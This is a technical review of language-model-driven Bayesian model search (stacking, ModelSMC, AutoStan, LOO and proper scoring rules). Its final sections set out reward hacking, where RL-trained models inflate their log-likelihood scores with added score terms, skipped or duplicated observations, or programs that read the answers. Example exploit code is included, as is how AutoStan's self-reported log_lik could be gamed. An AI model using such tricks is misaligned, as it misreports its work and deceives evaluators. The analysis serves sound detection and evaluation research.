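For the 54 heads in 100 flips, stacking gives weights of 0.57 to the 0.8 coin and 0.43 to the 0.2 coin. The combined chance of heads on the next flip is 0.54, close to the true 0.5, while Bayesian model averaging puts it at almost exactly 0.8. The stacking weights only describe a useful mixture, so the 0.57 doesn't mean that the 0.8 coin has a 57% chance of being the right model.

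A mixture can't reproduce a true process that combines the candidates in some way other than a weighted average, as Yoo (2018) notes in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. If an outcome is the sum of two effects and each program contains one of them, no set of weights adds the effects together, so modeling the sum requires a third program.

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, including Domke, tried stacking on generated programs. A language model wrote 250 programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Their version of stacking uses a lower bound on each leave-one-out prediction and a penalty that pulls the weights towards those from Z. The held-out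 scores are log predictive densities, so higher is better.

| Hazard | Largest weights from Z | Largest stacking weights | Held-out score, weights from Z | Held-out score, stacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, but the predictions were no better. Bhide and colleagues think the spread represents uncertainty about the model more fairly, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this. The flood result gives a reason to doubt it, because moving 41% of the weight to a second program left the score unchanged to three decimal places. This suggests that the two programs make nearly identical predictions, in which case stacking only divided the weight between two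 versions of one model. The flood programs were also poor, which no weighting rule can fix. Even if their score of −370 is the total for all ten test counties, it comes to −37 nats per county.

They also removed duplicate programs before computing the weights. This saves computation, but it discards the information about how often the language model generated each program, which is how the model's prior enters Domke's average.

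### ModelSMC: rewriting programs between rounds

Domke's language model writes all its programs without learning how any of them did. ModelSMC, which Wahl and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, lets the language model improve a population of simulator programs over several rounds. (Murphy's Model Discovery Agent also keeps a weighted pool, which it uses to choose experiments.) Each round has three steps:

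1. **Resample.** If a few programs hold most of the weight, draw a new population of the same size, choosing programs in proportion to their weights.
2. **Rewrite.** Keep each program unchanged with a probability of 80%. Otherwise, have the language model write a new version, using up to three of the program's ancestors and written feedback on how they performed.
3. **Reweight.** Give each program a weight proportional to its estimated marginal likelihood on all the data.

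In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the rewriting. Each run took 50 programs through 15 rounds and produced about 150 new programs.

Wahl and colleagues prove a consistency theorem for an idealised version. As the population grows, the weighted average of any bounded quantity converges to its average under the true posterior over programs, and the variance falls in proportion to 1/N. The theorem has four assumptions:

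- **Coverage.** The language model can generate every program that has a non-zero posterior probability. If it can't, the result is the posterior restricted to the programs it can reach.
- **Bounded weights.** No importance weight exceeds some fixed limit.
- **Independence.** After resampling, the system generates the new programs independently of each other.
- **Exact likelihoods.** The weights use each program's true marginal likelihood.

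According to the paper, the first assumption can't be verified formally and the second is hard to verify. The practical algorithm doesn't fully meet the third because rewriting depends on each program's history. It also doesn't fully meet the fourth, because a neural network estimates the likelihoods. The algorithm runs with 50 programs as its particles, while SMC normally uses 100 to 100,000.

Another departure concerns the rewriting step. The feedback describes how earlier versions fitted the data, so new programs already lean towards a good fit before they receive any weight. The correct weight would include a factor to compensate:

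p(x | m) × p(m | ancestors) / q(m | ancestors, feedback)

Here p is the prior probability of the new program, and q is the probability that the language model writes it given the feedback. Nobody can compute q for this purpose, so ModelSMC leaves the factor out.

### Counting the data more than once

ModelSMC also applies the same data in every round, and its appendices show that this can count them repeatedly. The derivation starts from a target distribution for a sequence of K programs, one per round:

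Πₖ p(mₖ | m₁, …, mₖ₋₁) p(x | mₖ)

The target includes the full marginal likelihood K times. Wahl and colleagues state that each program in the sequence, taken on its own, still follows the ordinary posterior. That would be true if every program were independent of its ancestors, because the target would then be a product of K separate posteriors. But most programs in ModelSMC are copies of their ancestors, and most of the rest are revisions of them. If all K programs are copies of the same one, the target is proportional to p(m) p(x | m)^K, which counts the data K times.

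The algorithm shows the same effect. Resampling copies programs in proportion to their Z, and the next reweighting step multiplies in the full Z again. So a surviving program's Z counts once, plus once for every resampling its line has been through. Suppose two programs are 3 nats apart, so the correct odds are 20 to 1. After one resampling, the expected odds are about 400 to 1, and after four they are over 3 million to 1. This leaves out the rewriting step, which adds new competitors but doesn't correct the weights of the copies.

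The consistency proof uses a different weight, which cancels the repetition by dividing by the ancestor's target probability. According to a remark after the proof, copied programs also keep their previous weights, but the published algorithm recalculates them from the full likelihood. Tempered SMC, which Wahl and colleagues mention as a possible extension, avoids the problem because its partial steps add up to one full use of the data.

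Their validation experiment couldn't have revealed the error. They replaced the language model with random draws from 20 fixed candidates, one of which had generated the 1,000 observations. The true candidate grew to about 80% of the population, as the settings imply. Resampling fills the population with the true candidate, and the next step replaces a fifth of the programs at random, which leaves 81% on average. With so much data, the true candidate's posterior probability is practically 1 whether the data are counted once or ten times. A test with two nearly equal candidates would have been more informative.

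Double counting does not change which of two programs has the higher Z, so ModelSMC can still work as a search. But its weights exaggerate the differences between programs and shouldn't be read as posterior probabilities.

### An epidemic, a kidney and a neuron

Wahl and colleagues tested ModelSMC on a simulated epidemic, a model of how the kidney regulates potassium, and recordings of neurons. They compared it with FunSearch+, an evolutionary search that uses scores to choose which earlier programs to include in the prompt, and with a version of ModelSMC that keeps only one program and rewrites it every round. The table shows the median, over ten runs, of the negative log marginal likelihood of each run's best program. Lower values are better.

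| Task | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC, 50 programs | ModelSMC, one program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic | −48,794 | −45,835 | −57,028 |
| Neuron | 254.6 | 256.0 | 243.3 |
| Kidney | not applicable | 42.9 | 36.5 |

Wahl and colleagues call these results comparable, but the single program had the best median on all three tasks. On the kidney task, the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap (41.5 to 45.6 for the population, 35.0 to 38.3 for the single program). In variations on the neuron task that held the number of new programs constant, five programs over 150 rounds reached 248.0, while 150 programs over five rounds reached 267.0. Repeated revision therefore seems to help more than a large population. However, these scores measure only the best program, so they don't test the argument for a population, which is that it represents several explanations at once.

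For the kidney task, Wahl and colleagues took a published simulator and replaced its mechanism for aldosterone, a hormone that regulates potassium, with a constant. ModelSMC had to restore the mechanism from 40 measurements of potassium and aldosterone, taken at five times under each of four diets. In every run, most of the weight went to a narrow family of feedback mechanisms similar to the original. Wahl and colleagues take the lack of competing mechanisms to mean that the data rule out other explanations. However, double counting would also eliminate competing mechanisms, and the language model may have known the published one.

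The neuron task started from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how ion currents make a neuron fire. ModelSMC searched for missing currents using ten recordings from mouse cortex, each reduced to seven summary statistics. Of the 1,445 usable programs from ten runs, 75% added only an M-type current, a slow potassium current that slows firing under steady input. Another 15% combined it with a persistent sodium current.

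The paper's two accounts of the weights are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, programs with only the M-type current had the lowest weights among the extensions, and adding a second current raised them substantially. The appendix ranks the M-type family first in nine of the ten runs and calls this a stable conclusion. The 75% share can't show which account is right, because it counts proposals, which the feedback steered. Wahl and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which the feedback on the unmodified simulator already recommends an M-type current as the "canonical addition".

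## Selecting models by held-out prediction, and the cost of reusing the test set

The main alternative to the marginal likelihood is the log predictive density on held-out data, which depends much less on the prior. It also suits an unsupervised search because it gives a single number for any model of the same outcomes. However, a search has to reuse the same test points many times, and each time it can favor models that fit chance patterns in those points.

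### Why honest probabilities score best

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a reward that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution Q maximizes their expected reward by forecasting Q. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower expected reward.

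If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 for heads has an average log score of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.61. A forecast of 0.9 averages −0.76, and a forecast of 1 averages minus infinity because it gives tails zero probability. If the score were instead the probability assigned to the outcome, a forecast of 0.7 would average 0.58 and a forecast of 1 would average 0.70, so forecasters could score higher by exaggerating.

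The general proof for the log score is short. If q is the true distribution and p the quoted one, the expected advantage of p over q is

Σ q log(p/q) ≤ log Σ q(p/q) = log Σ p = log 1 = 0

The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the two sides are equal only if p = q. The shortfall is the KL divergence. The last step relies on the quoted probabilities adding up to 1.

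With continuous data, a forecaster can submit a valid probability density and still exploit how the outcomes were recorded. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting contest in which contestants submitted densities even though the true values were discrete, so they could improve their scores by putting very tall, narrow spikes on the possible values. They also discuss a strictly proper alternative, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which gives credit for probability placed near the true value and doesn't have this problem.

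### Computing LOO from a single fit

Computing LOO directly requires a new fit for every data point. The usual shortcut reuses the posterior draws from one fit to all the data. To predict point i, it weights each draw θ by 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which cancels that point's contribution to the posterior. A few extreme draws can dominate the result, as with the harmonic mean estimator of Z.

*Pareto smoothed importance sampling* reduces the largest weights by fitting a curve to their tail, and the curve's shape gives a warning value k̂ for each point. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) ran 37 combinations of models and datasets 100 times each and concluded that the total is trustworthy only when every k̂ is below 0.7. RefineStat used a looser check, which passed a program if the shortcut worked for 80% of the points. Vehtari and Bockting also note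 that the errors for different points tend to go in the same direction because they come from the same draws. Software that treats them as independent understates the error of the total.

Leave-one-out cross-validation works poorly on some datasets, even with a reliable approximation. In their 2015 paper, Vehtari and colleagues warned that the approximation can greatly understate predictive accuracy in a hierarchical model with one data point per group, which is the form of the eight-schools data.

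### The dispute over LOO

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, object that LOO gives little support to a simple law even when all the data agree with it. Suppose someone sees n swans, all white. One model says that every swan is white, and the other gives the proportion of white swans a uniform prior. The law predicts each left-out swan with probability 1 and the other model with probability n/(n + 1), so the law's lead in LOO is

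n log((n + 1)/n)

The law's LOO lead stays below 1 nat, however many white swans are observed. After 100 swans it is 0.995 nats, while the marginal likelihood favours the law by 101 to 1. The flexible model predicts each swan after learning from the other n − 1, so its shortfall per swan shrinks roughly as 1/n and the total over n swans stays bounded. Converting the LOO totals into model weights therefore never gives the law more than 0.731. If the flexible model uses a common prior that favours proportions near 0 and 1, the law's weight falls as more white swans arrive.

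Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that LOO totals shouldn't be converted to weights this way, and that nobody should pick the higher-scoring model without looking at the uncertainty of the difference in scores. They also doubt that any candidate model is ever exactly true. After many white swans have been observed, the two models make nearly the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster uses. For weights, they recommend stacking, which gives the law a weight of 1.

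Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) point out in *Rejoinder* that stacking would give the law that weight after only two swans. They also give an example in which a coin lands heads in 10 of 20 flips, and three models put its probability of heads below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, or above 0.75. The middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, but its stacking weight is 0. An equal mixture of the two outer models, neither of which is plausible, gives each left-out flip a probability of 0.498, slightly more than the middle model's 0.479.

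The disagreement is mostly about purpose. Gronau and Wagenmakers want to measure evidence for and against theories, and their examples show that LOO does this poorly. That flaw is tolerable in a search for programs that predict well, where noise is a more serious problem. Vehtari and colleagues concede that cross-validation is too noisy to choose between models that differ little, and that the problem gets worse when there are many such models, as when a language model writes twenty variations on one program.

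### AutoStan: a coding agent and one number

BoxLM and ModelSMC surround the language model with critics, example programs and resampling. Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, tried doing without them. A general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received 56 lines of instructions and a short description of each dataset. It then repeated four steps:

1. Read the training data and the log of earlier attempts.
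2. Edit one Stan file, changing any part of the model.
3. Run a script that fits the model and prints its NLPD on the test set, along with sampler diagnostics such as divergences and R̂.
4. Keep the change or revert it, and record the reason.

The agent stopped after three failures in a row or 20 iterations. It could run the script but not read it, and file permissions kept it out of the test data. For each test point, the script averages the density over the S posterior draws before taking the logarithm:

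NLPD = −(1/N) Σₙ log [(1/S) Σₛ p(yₙ | θₛ)]

Dürr's main example is a simulated regression with 500 training points and 200 test points. The true curve is 2 sin(1.2x) + 0.3x, and the noise is largest near x = 3. About 6% of the training points are outliers, shifted by 10 to 15 units, but the test set has none. The true curve and noise level score 1.144 on the test set, which is the best possible result. These are the changes that the agent kept:

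| Iteration | Change | NLPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Straight line with normal errors | 2.1589 |
| 1 | Cubic curve, and Student-t errors, which tolerate outliers | 1.3181 |
| 2 | Sine wave of fixed frequency plus a straight line | 1.3060 |
| 4 | Noise level that rises or falls steadily with x | 1.2952 |
| 5 | Noise level that can also peak (quadratic on the log scale) | 1.2854 |
| 7 | Frequency estimated from the data | 1.2844 |
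| 8 | Explicit mixture of normal points and outliers | 1.2635 |
| 9 | Spread of the outliers fixed at 10 | 1.2325 |
| 11 | More flexible noise level (cubic on the log scale) | 1.2256 |

The agent rejected the other six changes. At iteration 10 it went back to estimating the spread of the outliers, and R̂ rose to 1.52 because the two components of the mixture could swap roles. The agent reverted the change.

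The first change, which many statisticians would make after looking at a plot, accounts for 90% of the total improvement. The later changes are more impressive because most of them match features that Dürr had put into the simulation. The agent could not have avoided much of the remaining gap of 0.081. A model that assigns 6% of its probability to outliers has only 94% left for the ordinary points, which worsens its score by about 0.06 nats per point on a test set without outliers.

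TabPFN, the pretrained network that ModelSMC used to estimate likelihoods, scored 1.250, slightly worse than AutoStan's 1.226, and it doesn't produce a readable model. However, AutoStan's score is the best of 15 attempts on those 200 points, while TabPFN's predictions weren't tuned to them.

### Improvements that weren't in the data

Dürr ran AutoStan on five more problems, four of them simulated:

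| Dataset | Training / test points | First model | Best model | True model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, small | 68 / 30 | 2.248 | 1.124 | 0.944 |
| 20 groups, small | 160 / 40 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.494 |
| 20 groups, large | 800 / 200 | 1.4036 | 1.4014 | 1.4039 |
| 15 groups with different slopes | 300 / 75 | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
| German football, 2024/25 | 207 / 99 matches | 1.566 | 1.543 | unknown |

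The agent recognised familiar structures quickly. It wrote a hierarchical model for the 20 groups on its first attempt, although the columns had uninformative names. For the football results, it started with a standard model that gives each team an attacking and a defensive strength. In an earlier run without labels, it guessed from the small paired counts that the data came from a sport.

On the large version of the 20 groups, the best program scored better than the true model. The true model has the lowest expected NLPD, but on a particular set of 200 points a wrong model can beat it by luck. The agent's first program was 0.0003 ahead of the true model, and four accepted changes widened the lead by 0.0022. One of the four was the non-centred form, which leaves the model unchanged, so its gain of 0.0001 can only be sampling noise. Two others introduced Student-t errors and a separate noise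 level for each group, although Dürr had simulated normal errors with the same spread everywhere.

The agent then checked the Student-t errors by switching back to normal ones. The NLPD rose by 0.002, which Dürr counts as confirmation that the Student-t errors helped. But the check used the same 200 points on which Student-t errors had already scored better, so it couldn't show whether the improvement was due to chance.

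Something similar happened with the varying slopes. By iteration 1, the agent had given each group its own straight line, which is how Dürr generated the data, and the score was 1.309. It then added curvature for each group and finally replaced the curves with lines that bend at x = 0, reaching 1.274. Dürr describes both this result and the score that beat the true model's as mild overfitting to the test set.

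### How much luck to expect

When two models are scored on the same test points, most of the noise from the choice of points is common to both scores, so the uncertainty in comparing them depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from point to point. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, its average over 200 test points has a standard error of 0.1/√200, or about 0.007 nats.

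McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, give a formula for how far the best of K equally good models will seem to be ahead:

σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

Here σ is the standard error and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 20 candidates, the formula gives 1.96 standard errors, while the exact value is 1.87. In the example, the winner therefore looks about 0.013 better than it is. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 0.023 for a thousand.

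Keeping or reverting one change at a time can do more damage, because lucky gains accumulate. A useless change with a standard error of 0.007 has an even chance of seeming to help. If the agent keeps such changes only when they seem to help, the average gain per change tried is 0.0028, so twenty independent useless changes would improve the score by about 0.056. With only 75 test points, as in the varying-slopes problem, a dozen would improve it by about 0.055, which is more than the 0.035 that AutoStan gained there after iteration 1. Dürr doesn't report paired differences, so the standard deviation of 0.1 used here is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that luck could easily produce gains of this size.

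The football result needs the same caution. Giving each team its own home advantage improved the NLPD by 0.003 on 99 matches. Dürr interprets the estimates, in which Dortmund benefits most from playing at home and Heidenheim not at all, but such a small improvement is very weak evidence that the teams differ in this way.

The winning model can have an inflated score and still be a good choice. In McLatchie and Vehtari's simulated regressions with up to 100 candidates, the winner's score was substantially too optimistic, but the loss in actual predictive performance was negligible. The danger is greater for someone who reads the winning program as an explanation, because a spurious bend in the fitted curve is a false claim about the data even if it doesn't harm the predictions.

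### When reuse does little harm

Results from machine-learning agents are more reassuring, at least with large test sets. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents worked to improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations. When the agents saw only the validation score, performance on a separate holdout set kept pace with it on all eight datasets. The agents overfitted when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. In that experiment, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

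The validation sets for seven of these tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. AutoStan's test sets had 30 to 200 points. With 5,000 points, the standard error in the example above would be 0.0014, a fifth of its value with 200 points.

In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on a large benchmark from its results on 32 of the tasks. The agent saw only its validation error on six models. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. The improvement did not carry over to a seventh model, which the search never used and where the error went from 3.90 to 4.00.

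### Safer ways to reuse a test set

The simplest remedy is a second test set that the search never uses, on which the researcher scores the final model once. AutoStan had no such set, although for the simulated problems Dürr could easily have generated thousands of new points and measured the overfitting directly. Dürr does suggest cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time. With real data, a researcher could sensibly guide the search by LOO on the training data and save the test set for the end. Selection could still inflate the chosen model's LOO score, but it wouldn't affect the final test score.

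A stricter rule for accepting changes also helps, but it can reject changes that capture real features of the data. If AutoStan had required a gain of two standard errors, or 0.014 in the example, it would have rejected five of the eight changes in the main regression, taken one at a time. Those five include the sine wave and the changing noise level, which are both in the data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a procedure that allows repeated use of a holdout set with a guarantee. For each query, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout result with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these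 noisy holdout results. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows with the square of the holdout set's size.

For a test set like AutoStan's, the noise would be too large. The guarantee depends on a privacy parameter, 2B/(σn), which limits the influence of any single point. With n = 200 points and a budget of B = 20, keeping this parameter at 1 requires noise of σ = 0.2 on results scaled from 0 to 1. Almost all of AutoStan's improvements were smaller than 0.05 nats.

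Bertran and colleagues limited the feedback in another way, telling their agent only whether each model had beaten the best so far. This agent did as well as one that saw the full score. They also proved error bounds for this method. With 5,000 validation points, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 200 points, the same formula gives a margin of 12 to 23 percentage points. The bounds also require a loss between 0 and 1, so they don't directly apply to the log score, which a single bad prediction can make arbitrarily poor.

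The most thorough option is *nested cross-validation*, which repeats the entire search on each part of the data and scores the result on the rest. McLatchie and Vehtari consider that it requires too much computation for many searches. An agent can at least start each repetition with no memory of the others, which a human analyst can't do.

### When the program reports its own score

The log score rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster commits to a probability distribution before seeing the outcome, and the number that counts is the logarithm of what that distribution gave to the outcome. AutoStan leaves both conditions to the program under evaluation. The script passes the test responses to the agent's Stan program in a variable called `response_test` and reads the score from a vector, `log_lik`, that the program outputs. For a model with normal errors, an honest program contains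 something like this:

```stan
for (n in 1:N_test)
  log_lik[n] = normal_lpdf(response_test[n] | mu_test[n], sigma);
```

Dürr describes no check on these numbers. If the program set every entry to 0, the NLPD would be 0, far better than the true model's 1.144. A program could also use `response_test` while fitting, in which case its densities would be genuine but wouldn't be predictions. The file permissions prevent neither, because the program can use the test data even if the agent can't see them.

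A mistake could have the same effect. Modellers often divide the responses by their standard deviation before fitting. If that standard deviation is 3 and the program computes `log_lik` on the rescaled responses, the NLPD improves by log 3, or 1.1 nats. That is more than the agent gained in the 500-point run, and the keep-or-revert rule would keep the change.

The instructions in Dürr's appendix don't rule any of this out. They set NLPD as the only metric and `log_lik` as "the only interface contract", and they bar the agent from reading the protected files, but they don't define what `log_lik` must contain or forbid other uses of `response_test`. Dürr argues that NLPD "cannot be gamed by over- or under-confident predictions". This is true of genuine predictive densities, but it doesn't cover a program that outputs something else.

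Dürr reports no abuse, and the published scores show no sign of it. On the simulated problems, the best program beat the true model only once, by 0.0025, whereas an invented score could have beaten it by any amount. The football data have no known true model for comparison, but Dürr has published the Stan programs, so anyone can inspect them.

Switching to LOO wouldn't remove the weakness, because in Stan the usual LOO software also relies on a log likelihood that the program computes. A safer design would give the program only the test predictors and have it output simulated responses. The evaluator could then compute the CRPS, which in its lower-is-better form is

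average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

where y is the true response and X and X′ are independent simulated ones. A collection of simulated responses always has a total probability of 1, and the program never receives y. The result is in the units of the data instead of nats, so it can't stand in for a log score. To keep the log score, the evaluator could ask for the parameters of a standard distribution at each test point and work out the density itself.

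## Likelihood hacking: raising the score without fitting the data better

AutoStan's agent followed written instructions and was not trained on the scores its programs reported. Karwowski and colleagues studied training that updates a language model's weights to raise the score. Some of the resulting programs reported scores that no probability model could reach. The researchers call this failure *likelihood hacking* and define it by a property of the program, so identifying it doesn't require guessing what the program's author intended.

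### The definition

A program exhibits likelihood hacking if its marginal likelihood Z(y) does not sum or integrate to 1 over all possible datasets y. This sum or integral is the program's total data mass, M. In a regression, where the program also takes inputs x, M must be 1 for every x.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the score went up. A program with M = 0.3 meets it just as one with M = 10,000 does, although it will usually score worse than one with M = 1. The definition also excludes the program that has the observed flips typed into it as biases, because that program's M is 1. M can also differ from 1 because of an error in the scoring rather than in the program. For example, M falls to about 0.25 when Stan drops the constant of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1.

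It helps to split the score into two parts. Dividing every Z(y) by M gives a proper distribution over datasets, q(y) = Z(y)/M, and then

log Z(y) = log q(y) + log M

The first term is the score the program would get if its probabilities over all possible datasets summed to one. The second term is the same for every dataset, so it contains no information about the one that occurred.

### Why held-out data don't help

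Testing on new data is the standard defence against models that memorise their training data, and Karwowski and colleagues build it into their formal setting. The program's author sees only the training data. A trusted evaluator then draws the test data and runs the program on them. But, as in AutoStan, the untrusted program computes its own score.

If h is the true distribution of the data and H is its entropy, the average score on new data is

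average of log Z = −H − KL(h ‖ q) + log M

For an honest program, the last term, log M, is 0. The entropy is fixed, so only bringing q closer to the true distribution can raise the average. If M can vary, increasing log M raises the score just as well and is much easier.

If a coin's bias is drawn from a uniform distribution, the entropy of three flips is 1.94 nats, so no program whose probabilities sum to 1 can average a log score above −1.94 on new sets of three flips. A program with a uniform prior reaches that limit. Adding a constant of 9.21 to its log score raises the average to 7.27, even on flips that were not used to write or fit the program.

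Testing on held-out data detects memorisation. The program with hard-coded biases of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.001 scores −0.003 on the flips 1, 1, 0 but −6.9 on new flips of 0, 1, 0. A program that computes the biases from the data at run time still scores well on the new flips, because it receives them as input too.

### Worked examples on three flips

The simplest exploit adds a constant to the score. One program from the training runs contained a score term equal to −log(0.0001) − log(0.9999), which is 9.21 regardless of the flips or the bias. Since e^9.21 is about 10,000, the term multiplies all eight Z values by 10,000, and M rises from 1 to 10,000. The posterior doesn't change, so someone who looked only at the fitted bias would see nothing wrong.

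A score term can also depend on the parameters. Call it s(θ). For each value of θ, an honest likelihood adds up to 1 over all datasets, so the data drop out of the sum and

M = average of e^s(θ) over the prior

This formula separates legitimate uses of a score term from hacks. Suppose the prior on the bias is uniform and the program adds log(6θ(1 − θ)). The average of 6θ(1 − θ) is 1, so M = 1, and the term only changes the uniform prior into one that favours biases near 1/2. Without the 6, M is 1/6 and the score is 1.8 nats too low. This omission meets the definition of likelihood hacking, though it is unlikely to be deliberate.

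Three programs from the two training runs added −log θ − log(1 − θ), with 0.000001 added inside each logarithm to avoid infinities. With a uniform prior, this gives M = 27.6. The size of the increase depends heavily on the data. For 1, 1, 0 the log score rises from −2.48 to −0.69, which is still a plausible score for an honest model. For 1, 1, 1 it rises to 2.5, because the term is largest for biases near 0 and 1, and three 1s are consistent with a bias near 1.

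Observing the data twice sounds as if it should double the reward, but on coin flips it does the opposite. A probability is at most 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. With a uniform prior, a sequence with k heads gets

Z = ∫ [θᵏ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ]² dθ = (2k)! (6 − 2k)! / 7!

This is 1/7 for each of the two sequences whose flips all match and 1/105 for each of the other six. M is therefore 2/7 + 6/105 = 0.34, and the score for 1, 1, 0 drops from −2.48 to −4.65. The program also counts three flips as six, so its posterior is narrower than it should be.

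Continuous data are different, because a density can be larger than 1. If a program observes a single value twice under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

M = ∫ N(y; μ, σ)² dy = 1 / (2σ√π)

For σ = 0.1, M is 2.82, and double counting raises the average log score from 0.88 to 1.77 nats on data drawn from this distribution. For σ = 1, M is 0.28 and double counting lowers the score. Whether double counting raises the score therefore depends on the units. If σ is 0.1 metres, for example, expressing it as 10 centimetres reduces M from 2.82 to 0.028.

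A program can do without the observation altogether. If it never observes the flips, nothing is added to the log score, so Z is 1 for all eight sequences and M is 8. Its score of 0 is the highest that any honest program could possibly get. Or it can read the answer first:

```python
def model(data):
    with pm.Model() as m:
        bias = 0.01 + 0.98 * data["y"]
        pm.Bernoulli("flip", p=bias, observed=data["y"])
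    return m
```

This program sets the bias to 0.99 for each flip that came up heads and 0.01 for each that came up tails. Each of the eight sequences then has Z = 0.99³ = 0.970, so M = 7.76. Dividing by M gives every sequence a probability of 1/8, the same as under the fair-coin model. Before this division, the program's log score is −0.03, compared with −2.08 for the fair coin.

Another exploit is possible in the small formal language that Karwowski and colleagues use for their proofs, where a program can observe a value under the sum of two distributions. The unweighted sum of two densities integrates to 2 instead of 1, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the score for each observation. A proper mixture weights the densities so that their sum integrates to 1.

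| Program, with a uniform prior where it uses one | Log score for 1, 1, 0 | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | −2.48 | 1 |
| Constant of 9.21 added | 6.73 | about 10,000 |
| Term −log θ − log(1 − θ) added | −0.69 | 27.6 |
| Flips observed twice | −4.65 | 0.34 |
| Flips never observed | 0 | 8 |
| Biases of 0.99 or 0.01 read from the flips | −0.03 | 7.76 |
| Each flip observed under two added copies of its distribution | −0.41 | 8 |

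A score above 0 proves that something is wrong with the program, since no honest program can give a sequence of flips a probability above 1. But only one of the six dishonest programs in the table has a positive score on these flips. Finding the others requires computing M, which takes eight evaluations for three flips and about a million for twenty.

### Training on three flips

For the main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to write PyMC programs. Each prompt came with one dataset of three flips from a coin whose bias they drew from a uniform distribution. The reward was an SMC estimate of the program's log Z on those same flips, capped at 20 nats to keep training stable. Code that failed to run received a separate failure reward. This experiment had no held-out data, so the argument about test sets rests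 on the mathematics and a later experiment in Stan.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The language model writes many programs for the same prompt, and each program's *advantage* is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. Here each training step used 800 programs, in five groups of 160. If 159 programs in a group score the same and one scores higher, that one has an advantage of 12.6, however small its lead. A single successful exploit can therefore strongly affect the update.

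Honest modelling could improve the score in this task by only a fraction of a nat, while a crude constant could add 20 nats. The true model averages −1.94 on such flips and the fair coin −2.08, a difference of 0.14 nats.

Karwowski and colleagues did two runs, of 29 and 28 steps:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
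| Programs at the cap of 20 nats | 5 | 12 |
| Programs with a `pm.Potential` score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Highest share with M ≠ 1 in any one check | 12.5% | 20% |

The positive rewards are the clearest result. Estimation error might push a legitimate score slightly above 0, but the outliers scored between 7 and 20 nats. Every program above 3 nats contained an added score term. A later numerical audit covered 108 programs with positive rewards, including one from the unfinished last step of each run. It found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22.

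The last row of the table is much weaker evidence. Every five steps, Karwowski and colleagues computed M for a sample of 5 to 10 programs. At step 5, the check flagged one program out of eight (12.5%) in each run, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. A larger sample gives a better estimate. Across six runs without safeguards, the same kind of check flagged 11 of 961 programs, or 1.1%.

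The rows also measure different things. Most programs with a score term did not get a positive reward. Some of those terms may have been legitimate, some may have lowered the score, and others may have raised it but not above 0.

### What the programs contained

Nearly all the exploits in the appendix are score terms, in about ten variations. The published rewards show how some of them worked.

The program with the constant of 9.21 scored 8.39 nats. Without the constant it would have scored −0.82, which is plausible for an ordinary model of three identical flips, so the exploit accounts for all of the impossible part of the score.

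Another program added 10 nats if the bias was close to 1/2 and subtracted 1,000 if it wasn't, and its reward was 5.36. A fair coin gives any three flips a log probability of −2.08, so this reward is consistent with about 8% of the prior lying in the rewarded region (10 − 2.08 + log 0.08 ≈ 5.4). The program's M is about 1,700, and after normalisation it is just the fair coin.

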